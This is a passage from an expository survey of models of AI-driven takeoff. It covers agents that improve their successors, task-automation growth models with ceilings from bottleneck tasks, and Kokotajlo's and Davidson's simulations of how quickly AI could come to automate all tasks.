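Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge several omissions, most of which affect whether the gain from AI is only a jump. The model includes agents that work alone but not AI that helps people work faster. Such help would raise *p* in the equation, which would permanently speed up progress, including on hard problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants tried to make a training script run faster with AI help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If *p* rose by that factor in the example, the laboratory would stop using independent agents at a spending of 0.115 instead of 0.277, because people would make more progress for the same money. Progress after that point would be 80 percent faster.

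There is some evidence that the pace has risen by more than a single jump would explain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Estimates of the increase range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One jump followed by a return to the normal pace would not easily explain a doubling, but a quick succession of jumps, faster researchers, or both could.

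The model also leaves out directed search. People in the model keep searching the low branches that agents have already picked over. If they could skip those branches and search the harder half twice as fast, a budget of 1 with the same spending on agents would leave 24 percent of the problems unsolved instead of 30 percent. In this example, directed search makes people and agents more useful to each other without extending what agents can solve. Cunningham and Shetty say they don't know whether directed search would change their conclusions much.

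The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, but AI research needs scarce computing power for experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up roughly 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR attributes this partly to an inefficient set-up. The human contributors spent little on computing, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. That may not be true for large models, where testing a change to the training method can cost millions of dollars.

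Perhaps the most important omission is that human discoveries can open up new easy problems. If each hard problem that people solve reveals one easy problem, agents can solve that one too, and the benefit lasts as long as people keep making discoveries. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of work in which people and agents divided the labour somewhat like this. In one system, agents went through more than 150 iterations without escaping a trade-off between two goals, and a person then got around it by designing a separate processing step. Such a design change can give agents new details to improve.

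### Agents that improve their successors

In the static model, better agents arrive from outside. Cunningham and Shetty also wrote a version in which solving problems in AI research extends the reach of the next generation. Each generation solves every problem within its reach, and the next generation's reach is

*b* · (share of problems solved − *c*),

or zero if fewer than *c* have been solved. Here *b* is the reach gained per problem and *c* is the share that people must solve before the first useful agent exists. Until then, people make progress on their own with diminishing returns.

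Suppose the problems are evenly spread between difficulty 0 and 1, so that a reach of 0.7 covers 70 percent of them. Let *b* be 1.5 and *c* be 0.2. This example ignores any work that people have done on the harder problems. Agents with a reach of 0.7 build successors with a reach of 1.5 · (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.75. The next two generations reach 0.825 and 0.9375, so the gains are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1125. The generation after that can do everything people can.

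By the same formula, agents with a reach of 0.5 build successors with a reach of 0.45. A laboratory would therefore keep the agents it has, and progress would stall. The threshold is a reach of 0.6, at which agents build successors with the same reach.

Cunningham and Shetty state that progress with agents alone sustains itself if and only if *b* times the density of problems near the current reach is above one. This condition is necessary for acceleration but not sufficient. With evenly spread problems, the density is 1 and the product is 1.5 whether agents start at 0.7 or at 0.5, but agents that start at 0.7 make growing gains while agents that start at 0.5 stall. The condition determines only whether a gain leads to a larger gain. There must also be a first gain, which requires *b* · (*F(h)* − *c*) to be greater than *h*.

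Problems must also stay common at higher difficulties for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose problems above a difficulty of 0.8 are only a quarter as common as those below. Agents that start at 0.7 gain 0.05, 0.075 and 0.084 in the first three generations, with no sign of a slowdown, but only 0.032 and 0.012 in the next two. The difficulty they can handle levels off at 0.96, just short of what people can do.

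Past human work changes the condition again. People have already solved some of the problems that come within the agents' reach, and these add nothing to the total solved. If people have solved a share *w* of the problems beyond the agents' reach, the equation implies that gains grow only if *b* times the density times (1 − *w*) is above one. Cunningham and Shetty's condition omits the factor (1 − *w*). But the problems people have solved already count towards the total, so the agents start from a higher total. The table shows both effects for agents that begin with a reach of 0.5.

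| Share of harder problems that people have solved | Condition for growing gains (must exceed 1) | Reach of successive generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5, then a stall |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.72, 0.864, 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.825, 1.07 |

When half of the harder problems have been solved, the gains shrink from one generation to the next, yet agents overtake people sooner than in the other cases, so shrinking gains do not prove that takeoff will be slow. Beyond a reach of 1, people have solved nothing, so the factor (1 − *w*) disappears. The gains then depend entirely on how many problems lie just above human ability, which cannot be determined from records of human research.

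Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. It assumes for simplicity that every solved problem extends the agents' reach by the same amount, whether the solution was a minor adjustment or a deep idea. This assumption fits poorly with the rest of their argument. If deep ideas do more to make AI capable, agents that find mainly minor adjustments will gain less reach than the equation implies, and human contributions will matter more.

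### Growth spurts

In the apple-picking model every apple counts, whichever branch it grew on. The parts of a real AI system often depend on each other, and fast progress on one part then achieves little by itself. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two components of efficiency, *A*₁ and *A*₂, of which AI can help to improve only *A*₂. If training a model requires two processes and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* is given by

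1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose the two processes cost the same at first. Adding their costs in this way amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so even unlimited improvement in one process can only double overall efficiency, as with the firm's market reports. Initially, a 1 percent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once that process has improved tenfold, a further 1 percent improvement adds only 0.09 percent, and after a hundredfold improvement it adds about 0.01 percent.

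This weakens the feedback loop in two ways. AI becomes more capable only through overall efficiency, so each improvement to the second process does less to speed up the next. The falling contribution also raises the threshold for acceleration. The strengths of the two feedback loops normally have to sum to more than one, but here the sum must exceed 1.5 when the two processes cost the same, and 1.91 after a tenfold improvement in the second. The threshold approaches two as the second process becomes cheap, while the strength of the AI loop falls towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates until the first process accounts for nearly all of the cost, after which it can go no faster than people improve that process.

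A spurt can also end because the component is close to its limit. If a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a chip, already runs at half the speed the chip allows, no one can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of a thousand or more and may still improve a lot.

Which components get the boost probably depends on how easily agents can test their ideas. A quick test can show whether a change makes a trained model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture works at large scale can take an expensive training run. For the same reason, Cunningham and Shetty draw pretraining as a tree with most of its apples near the top. They don't measure this. If AI learned to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, agents could reach many of those apples.

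Evidence that current agents quickly run out of things they can find supports the idea of a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues cite the speedrun results as a sign that spending more on running agents does little for research on training, and they list diminishing returns to autonomous work among the main arguments against self-sustaining acceleration. But in a short summary for METR, two of them wrote that the evidence for these limits is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that nearly all findings about what agents cannot do concern models that developers have since replaced, which is a good reason for such caution.

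### Narrow and broad capabilities

A feedback loop in AI research requires only that AI be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only narrow capabilities, so AI could rapidly get better at designing AI while its usefulness in hospitals or on building sites grew no faster than before.

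Broad capabilities also accelerate only if each gain in efficiency improves them enough. Suppose the feedback loops have a combined strength of 1.3, so that efficiency accelerates. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities falls by 0.5 percent with every 1 percent gain in efficiency, the sum is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress in broad capabilities slows down. This could happen if the broader abilities need data that better algorithms can't replace. The same AI system would then have a fast takeoff measured by AI research and a slow one measured by economic output.

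Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic do not settle the question, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

The boundary between narrow and broad acceleration is not sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to also cover much of programming and mathematics, because a computer can check the results. They also describe how it could spread. AI that is good only at improving algorithms might find a method of learning from far fewer examples, and a system using it could pick up the skills for which data had been too scarce.

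## Economic models in which automation climbs from easy tasks to hard ones

If AI improves only one half of a training process, the other half soon limits overall progress. An economy faces the same limit across thousands of tasks, except that machines keep taking over new ones. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (of Jones's equation) modelled this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) to explain why two centuries of automation had left both the growth rate and the split of income between workers and owners of machines roughly stable. The tasks in their model recur, unlike Cunningham and Shetty's apples.

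### The ceiling on output

Suppose machines do a share *α* of all tasks and people do the rest. The economy spreads its machinery evenly over the automated tasks and its workers evenly over the human-only ones. If σ is 0.5 and one unit of machinery does as much as one worker, then *K* units of machinery and *L* workers produce an output *Y* given by

1/*Y* = *α*²/*K* + (1 − *α*)²/*L*.

Before any automation, output equals *L*. With unlimited machinery the first term vanishes, and output is *L*/(1 − *α*)². The human-only tasks therefore hold output to 4 times its starting level when machines do half of the tasks, and to 100 times when they do 90 percent. For any σ below one, the ceiling is

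(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

For the firm that writes market reports, the factor of 4 comes from two doublings. Unlimited writing by AI can only double the firm's output, because data work still limits it. But the firm's writers are then free to move to data work. If they do it equally well, the firm gets twice as much data, and output doubles again.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
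|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The last tasks matter so much because the ceiling depends on the share of tasks that only humans can do. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation multiplies the ceiling by the same factor as going from zero to 90 percent, although it involves a tenth as many tasks. At a σ of 0.5, each halving of the human-only share quadruples the ceiling, whether that means automating half of all tasks or one in a thousand.

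Improving machines at tasks they already perform raises output much less. In the equation above, the workers' share of income equals the ratio of output to the ceiling. If workers earn two thirds of all income, output is already at two thirds of the ceiling, and unlimited machinery would raise it by only 50%.

A ceiling can also be too high to matter for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, complain that many arguments about bottlenecks leave out how much growth the bottleneck would allow. Here it can allow a hundredfold rise in output, which would take 230 years at 2 percent annual growth. A shortage of machinery may well limit output before the ceiling does, since an economy that has automated 90 percent of its tasks needs 81 units of machinery per worker to get even halfway to the ceiling.

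### Steady automation, steady growth

Aghion and colleagues then assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year. The ceiling grows at that fraction divided by 1 − σ. If σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks per year gives growth of about 2 percent, so an economy can approach full automation without its growth accelerating.

In their simulation of this case, workers still earn about two thirds of all income in the long run, although they do a vanishing share of the tasks. Machines make the automated goods so cheap that most spending goes on whatever still needs people. Farming's share of spending has shrunk in a similar way because farming became so productive. The result holds only if the economy builds machinery fast enough to keep up with automation, and if automation is the only form of technical progress. If the machines also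 get better at the tasks they already do, growth tends to accelerate.

The same mathematics applies to research. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the shrinking set that remains, and the effective amount of research grows exponentially. Suppose AI takes over 10 percent a year, σ is 0.5, and *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 2. Effective research then grows by about 20 percent a year and technology by about 10 percent. That is fast, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. In this model, runaway growth is possible only after AI does all the research, and even then only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Aghion and colleagues note that AI might be better at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find.

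Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies this to a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines account for 20 percent of its research spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up its progress by only about 2 percent. The limit on its speed follows the same formula as the limit on output, so a laboratory that has automated 90 percent of its tasks could in principle work up to 100 times as fast if σ is 0.5. A very fast takeoff is therefore possible even if a small share of AI research tasks still needs humans, provided that all the researchers can move to those tasks.

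### With and without a hardest task

Aghion and colleagues assume the rate of automation, whereas Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive it from the difficulty distribution. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's difficulty by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform it. By this measure, walking over rough ground is difficult, though people find it effortless. Machines can do every task with a difficulty below *h*, their reach, which grows exponentially at a rate *g*.

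If task difficulty has a Pareto tail and the easiest task has difficulty 1, the share of tasks that only humans can do is *h*^(−*k*), where *h* is the highest difficulty automation can handle. Since *h* grows as *e*^(*gt*), the share shrinks as *e*^(−*kgt*). It falls at the constant rate *kg* and never reaches zero, which is the steady automation that Aghion and colleagues assumed. If *k* is 1, the share halves each time *h* doubles.

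If there is a hardest task, *h* passes it at some finite date and automation is complete. Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution puts the same number of tasks in each doubling of difficulty up to a maximum, so each doubling of *h* automates the same number of tasks. The table compares the two cases when people initially do half of the tasks, σ is 0.5, and the hardest task in the bounded case is ten doublings above the starting value of *h*.

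| Doublings of reach | Human-only share, Pareto (*k* = 1) | Ceiling on output | Human-only share, bounded | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 25% | 16 | 45% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4,096 | 25% | 16 |
| 9 | 0.1% | about 1 million | 5% | 400 |
| 10 | 0.05% | about 4 million | 0 | none |

In this example, automation is far ahead in the unbounded case, where there is no hardest task, until the last doubling. Whether a hardest task exists determines whether machines ever automate every task, which is separate from how fast they automate most of them. With a *k* of 0.1, people would still do 25 percent of the tasks after ten doublings, and the bounded case would be ahead from the first doubling on.

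With a Pareto tail, the ceiling grows at a constant rate, but in the bounded case its growth accelerates because each year's automation removes a larger fraction of what is left. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling in the bounded case grows 10 percent a year when 20 years remain, 40 percent when five remain and 200 percent when one remains. An economy could therefore look unremarkable for most of that period and then take off in the last few years.

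### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which machines begin by performing about 61 percent of tasks, workers earn about two thirds of income, and σ is 0.5.

| Scenario | Difficulty distribution | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto tail; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost in step with output |
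| Baseline AGI | Bounded; full automation after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded; full automation after 5 years | Takes off sooner, to the same 18% | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks fall quickly, and a Pareto tail remains | Follows the slow automation of the tail once machinery has caught up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

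Korinek and Suh assumed the dates of full automation. They took them from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who in May 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years, and set the difficulty of the hardest task to match. The simulations show what would follow if full automation happened on those dates, but they are not evidence that it will.

Once machines can do everything, output is proportional to machinery plus labour, and growth is limited by how fast the economy can turn saved output into more machines. This gives the figure of 18 percent a year. At that rate output doubles about every four years, which is close to what Christiano calls a slow takeoff.

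Wages depend on how fast machines are built relative to how fast tasks are automated. Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machinery takes over tasks that used up scarce labour. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. A worker earns more than a unit of machinery only while *K*/*L* is greater than *α*/(1 − *α*). The simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery per worker, and at that ratio workers would lose this advantage once machines could do 82 percent of the tasks. Wages would then be about 64 percent below where they began, even though there would still be tasks that only people could do. In the fourth scenario, the economy later builds enough machinery to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

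A Pareto tail is not enough to keep wages rising. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep rising only if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks at a rate of less than 18 percent a year. If *k* is 1 and automation's reach doubles every six months, that share shrinks by three quarters a year, and wages collapse even though some human tasks always remain.

If computation is what makes tasks hard, the business-as-usual scenario implies a strangely thick tail of hard tasks. Korinek and Suh note that the computing power behind leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months. At that speed, machines would take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year if *k* were about 0.007, meaning that each doubling of reach automates half a percent of what is left. Even if computing power doubled only every two years or so, as chip performance has, *k* would be only 0.03. Something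 else, such as missing software or clumsy robots, seems more likely to have held automation back for most of the past century. If so, the historical rate is a poor guide to how fast tasks will be automated once AI supplies what was missing. Researchers have tried to estimate *k* more directly, from how long tasks take people.

All four scenarios leave out research. When Korinek and Suh add it, they set σ to one for simplicity, which removes the ceiling. Growth then explodes once the automated share of research exceeds *β* times the human-only share of production. With a *β* of 3 and half of research automated, this happens when the human-only share of production is below one sixth. Growth can therefore explode while people still do some of the work, which is impossible with a σ below one. In another extension, minerals in fixed supply earn a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about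 ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and growth eventually stops without further technical progress.

### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They used official productivity figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five industries. They call complementary tasks "weak links".

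No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, and machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines tend to take over tasks with high labour costs first, since machines are often good at what people find hard.

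They set σ at 0.3, in line with a review of studies of how easily machinery replaces labour. The history of computing gives some support for a value below one. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to information technology has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it.

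Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the gain from automation came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If machines had improved just as fast but had done only the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its subsequent productivity growth.

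These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The loss from freezing automation falls to 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined since 1950 with automation frozen. The qualitative point is more robust because it follows from the ceiling, which prevents perfecting a fixed set of tasks from raising output for long.

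Jones and Tonetti simulated a future economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research, with a *β* of 3. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These estimates are still changing, and in slides from May 2026 titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) shows growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the fast version.

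Each version has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3 percent, or leave people a share that shrinks forever. In the slow version, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth rate during that time whether a hardest task exists. Balsinde (2026) reports the same delay from a talk by Jones and Tonetti, in notes that share the paper's title.

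The slow version is just below the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between automation and new ideas in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above one. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. By their approximate formula, a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the slow version's number to about 1.3 if nothing else changed. So a modest disagreement about σ is enough to change the forecast from growth that levels off to growth that explodes, although even an explosion could take decades to become visible.

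Some of the low estimates in this debate also depend on what happens to the workers AI replaces. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited output from all software tasks, about 2 percent of the economy, would raise total output by 2 percent or less. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain would be about 19 percent. From figures like these, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes that AI will add little to growth for years. But the calculation assumes that the replaced workers do no other work. If the former cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be 48 percent. Retraining takes time, so the gain may be closer to 19 percent at first.

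The main dispute is about the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than double the fastest path in Jones's slides, because machines would take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The ceiling holds whenever σ is below one, but the dates come from assuming that machines in general will improve no faster than computers did between 1987 and 2017. Jones and Tonetti have no evidence about AI that improves faster than this, and their model cannot rule it out.

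### Is there a hardest task?

The argument for a bound on task difficulty is that the brain is a physical organ with a finite capacity to compute, so no task that people perform can require unlimited computation. If the difficulty of the tasks machines can perform keeps growing exponentially, it must eventually exceed that of the hardest task a brain can do.

This argument seems sound, but it only limits what a machine would need if it worked as efficiently as the brain. The best known method for some tasks may need far more, or there may be no known method. We also can't tell from the argument how far away the hardest task is. If it is fifty doublings away, a bounded distribution and a Pareto tail are practically the same until very late.

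The limited historical evidence fits a tail somewhat better. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over about 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 percent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 percent since then. With a Pareto tail, this rate would be constant if reach grew exponentially. Under Korinek and Suh's bounded distribution, the automated share would have risen by the same number of percentage points each year, but the yearly gain fell from about 0.9 points in the first period to 0.4 in the last. However, the estimates come from a chatbot, and a Pareto distribution that stops abruptly at some maximum would have produced the same record.

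People may want humans to keep doing some tasks even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of these jobs would have the same effect as a tail of tasks that are never automated, and would keep wages growing after full automation had become possible. They matter much less for a takeoff inside an AI laboratory, where there are few tasks that people specifically want a human to do. Korinek and Suh give research its own difficulty distribution, and suggest that its tasks may be more complex on average than those in production. AI research could have a shorter or longer tail than the economy, so a bound for one may not hold for the other.

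### New tasks

All three models keep the list of tasks fixed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a rival explanation for past stability, which Aghion and colleagues discuss. In their model, people invent new tasks for human workers as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the automated share stays constant and *h* never catches up.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result, which people did long before. If tasks are defined narrowly enough, the list of tasks hardly changes. Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, adding one can lower output, because it can become another bottleneck. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so that a farmer tills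 the soil first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

Korinek and Suh's reply works only if a machine that can do each small task can also combine them, and combining them may be the hard part. Even so, new tasks won't necessarily keep people ahead of automation. Suppose the list of tasks grows by 1 percent a year and every new task needs people at first. If machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the share of tasks that only people can do settles at one third. If they take over 20 percent a year, it settles at about 5 percent. New tasks could have offset automation at its historical pace but fail to offset it at a much faster one. They don't slow automation at all if AI can do them as soon as they appear.

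In Korinek and Suh's model, *h* grows at a fixed rate regardless of what the machines are doing, and in Jones and Tonetti's, machines improve only as fast as the whole economy produces ideas. Neither model treats AI research separately from other work, though each newly automated task in AI research could raise *h*. The researcher Tom Davidson built this feedback loop into a simulation of takeoff.

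## Simulations of takeoff with easy and hard tasks

Three years before Davidson's model, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* (2020), a much smaller simulation that follows research projects instead of a whole economy. He described it as his first coding project.

### Projects made of random tasks

A project in Kokotajlo's simulation is a random list of tasks of various types, and a civilization must complete every task to finish the project. A project's difficulty is the effort it takes. The hardest projects need exponentially more tasks, and more types of task, than the easiest. Each finished project gives the civilization a bonus that lets it do some new types of task and speeds up some old ones. Quick projects get finished first, so the ones left are increasingly hard. But being able to do new types of task also makes new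 projects possible, some of them easy.

The bonuses also have diminishing returns. Each bonus draws random speeds for a random set of tasks, and the civilization adopts a new speed only if it is higher than the old one. As in Kortum's model of random search, the better the civilization already is at a task, the more draws it takes to improve.

Kokotajlo varied the research effort, letting the civilization work on every available project at once, work on 100 at a time, or increase its effort as its technology improved. He expected fixed effort to slow progress a lot, but it rarely changed the shape of the curve. The number of finished projects usually grew exponentially or faster, and in some runs steady exponential growth turned fairly quickly into a near-vertical rise. Growth sometimes stalled, but only near the beginning. In the same runs, the share of tasks that research had made faster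 rose from 0 to 100 percent in a jumpy but roughly straight line, so an observer tracking only that share would not have seen the explosion.

Growth also exploded when a substantial fraction of the task types were off limits to improvement, which Kokotajlo could not explain. One likely reason is that he counted finished projects. If a fifth of all task types are off limits, a project that uses three types at random avoids them about half the time, but one that uses thirty avoids them only about once in 800 times. The count can therefore explode because of small projects while nearly all the large ones stay slow. An economy that needs every task could not avoid the off-limits types in this way.

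Kokotajlo worried most about assumptions he had made without noticing, and about the probability distributions, which he had chosen hastily. Both can matter a lot. For example, if each bonus draws a task's speed from an exponential distribution, the best of 1,000 draws is on average about 7.5 times the mean. If each bonus instead draws the time a task takes, the shortest of 1,000 draws is on average a thousandth of the mean, so the task becomes about a thousand times faster. Both methods are natural ways to program a random improvement, but only the second makes explosive growth likely.

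He also listed simpler problems. Each simulated project has a single list of tasks, although real researchers can often replace one kind of work with another. He had made only a few runs, had not compared them systematically, and had not looked for settings that produce growth followed by stagnation.

Commenters added that the simulation has no time scale, so stagnation could begin one year or 100,000 years after a run ends. It also rules out a single project that makes all the others easy, and it can't distinguish progress in one company from progress across the world. The simulation shows that explosive growth is possible without a growing research budget, but not that it is likely, because that depends on distributions that Kokotajlo invented.

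### When better searching saves time

Kokotajlo's civilization never learns where to look for improvements. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated searchers that differ in exactly this skill. They test one hypothesis at a time, and a test takes equally long whoever runs it. A superintelligent searcher picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. An ordinary searcher picks the best one only 10 percent of the time. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the superintelligent searcher finds the next success faster by a factor of

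(0.9 + 0.1*r*) / (0.1 + 0.9*r*).

If every hypothesis leads to progress, the factor is 1 and intelligence is useless. If half do, the factor is about 1.7, and it approaches 9 as good hypotheses become very rare.

In Luuk's runs, the superintelligent searcher finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one when the remaining tasks were easy, and 7.5 times as fast when three quarters of the options were dead ends. Its time rose only from 12 steps to 13, while the ordinary searcher's rose from about 22 to nearly 100. Superior intelligence therefore saves little time on easy tasks and a lot when the possibilities are many and noisy. However, a large advantage over people doesn't necessarily mean fast progress. The ninefold limit comes from the 90 and 10 percent figures that Luuk chose, so it is not an estimate of how much better a real AI could search.

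### Davidson's effective-compute gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In his model, a task's difficulty is the minimum effective compute needed to train an AI to do it, so *h* is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. The *effective-compute gap* is the ratio of the *h* needed for all the tasks to the *h* needed for 20 percent of them.

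Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted a task only if firms could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustments. He admitted that the 20 percent starting point was fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 percent, and AI might already have transformed the economy by 50 percent.

His best guess for the gap was 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence was thin and pointed in different directions:

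- The training run for the language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes about five orders of magnitude.
- Studies of brain size and IQ suggest, if extrapolated very far, that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 IQ points. A model ten times as large might need a hundred times the training, so this points to about two orders.
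- Firms find it hard to automate only part of a job. AI that can usefully do 20 percent of the work may therefore be only slightly weaker than AI that can do all of it, which suggests a narrower gap.
- If the hardest tasks require training on work that lasts a month, and the easier ones only on work that lasts ten seconds, the gap is more than five orders.

To turn the gap into years, Davidson divided it by the growth rate of effective compute, which grows through better software, more computation per dollar and more spending on the largest training run. Without help from AI, he expected these to add about half an order of magnitude a year on average, or roughly a threefold increase. At that rate, a gap of four orders takes eight years. A gap of two orders would take only two or three, because developers can quickly gain about one order by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for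 a single run, and this one-off gain covers more of a narrow gap than of a wide one.

### The loop, step by step

The division leaves out the help that AI gives to AI research. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds it by repeating the same steps over and over:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
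2. It converts this into the share of tasks that AI can do. In the best-guess run, AI can do 20 percent at 10^32 operations, half at about 5 × 10^33 and everything at 10^36, counted as if developers still used the algorithms of 2020.
3. AI takes over these tasks in production, chip research and software research, as long as there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies. People immediately move to the remaining tasks.
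4. More production pays for larger training runs, chip research makes computation cheaper, and software research makes it more efficient. The next round starts from these higher values.

When AI can do about 6 percent of the economy's tasks, investors start spending much more on chips and research. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is two thirds, so the tasks that still need humans limit both output and research. Machinery also limits production and chip research, and computing power for experiments limits software research.

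The simulated crossing took about 12 years with human investment alone and about five years with help from AI. The 12 years is longer than the eight years calculated by simple division because the full model includes more bottlenecks.

A rough calculation explains most of this difference. Suppose the human-only share falls evenly from 80 percent to zero over the gap, and that progress doubles in speed when AI does half of the tasks, quadruples when it does three quarters, and so on. Each part of the gap then takes its usual time multiplied by the human-only share. That share averages 40 percent, so 12 years become 4.8, and the second half of the gap takes only a quarter of that time.

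Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The table shows how many years AI took to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent, in the runs where it reached 100 percent before 2100.

| Outcome | Whole economy | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (one run in ten is faster) | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Median | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
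| Slow (one run in ten is slower) | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

The median is shorter than five years partly because the median gap in these runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four. Takeoff takes longer in AI research because in many runs its tasks are easier to automate than those of the wider economy, so its takeoff is measured from an earlier point, when AI is weaker and helps less. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of the same simulation, gives a median of 3.6 years for the economy. The difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

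In his own forecast, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range to 0.3–20 years, because AI might improve in jumps and because real firms take time to use new systems. He also expected AI to take less than a year to go from doing everything people can to far surpassing them. By then, AI would multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold, so a doubling of software efficiency that used to take a year might take about a month.

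### Where the model is weak

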